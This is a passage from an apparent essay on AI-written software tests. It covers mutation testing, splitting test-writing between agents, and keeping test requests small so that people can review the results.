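Reading the code can still help a model find inputs worth testing. One agent could read the code and suggest inputs, while another sees only the specification and works out the expected results. Hamidi and colleagues tested something similar to the second agent's job, and the modest gains suggest that a person should still check the most important results. Using a different model for each job may also help, but probably not much, because Opus, Sol and Gemini missed many of the same mutants.

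Mutation testing is most useful for finding missing tests. A surviving mutant points to behaviour that no test checks, and the developer can write a test for it from the specification. Developers can also add mutations that standard tools often leave out, such as removing a statement that raises an error or emptying the code that handles one. A high score isn't a reason to release the program, because tests that treat its faults as correct behaviour can score just as well.

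The evidence for limiting the size of each function is weaker. Shi and colleagues found that tests for short, simple functions also tended to leave out negative numbers and empty inputs. Splitting a long function therefore wouldn't fix those omissions, and the pieces would still have to work together.

There is better evidence for limiting the size of each request. GPT-4o-mini, for example, covered more code when it tested one method at a time instead of a whole class. Small units with clear specifications should also be easier for people to check, which matters when there is too much code to review in full. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that humans no longer review.
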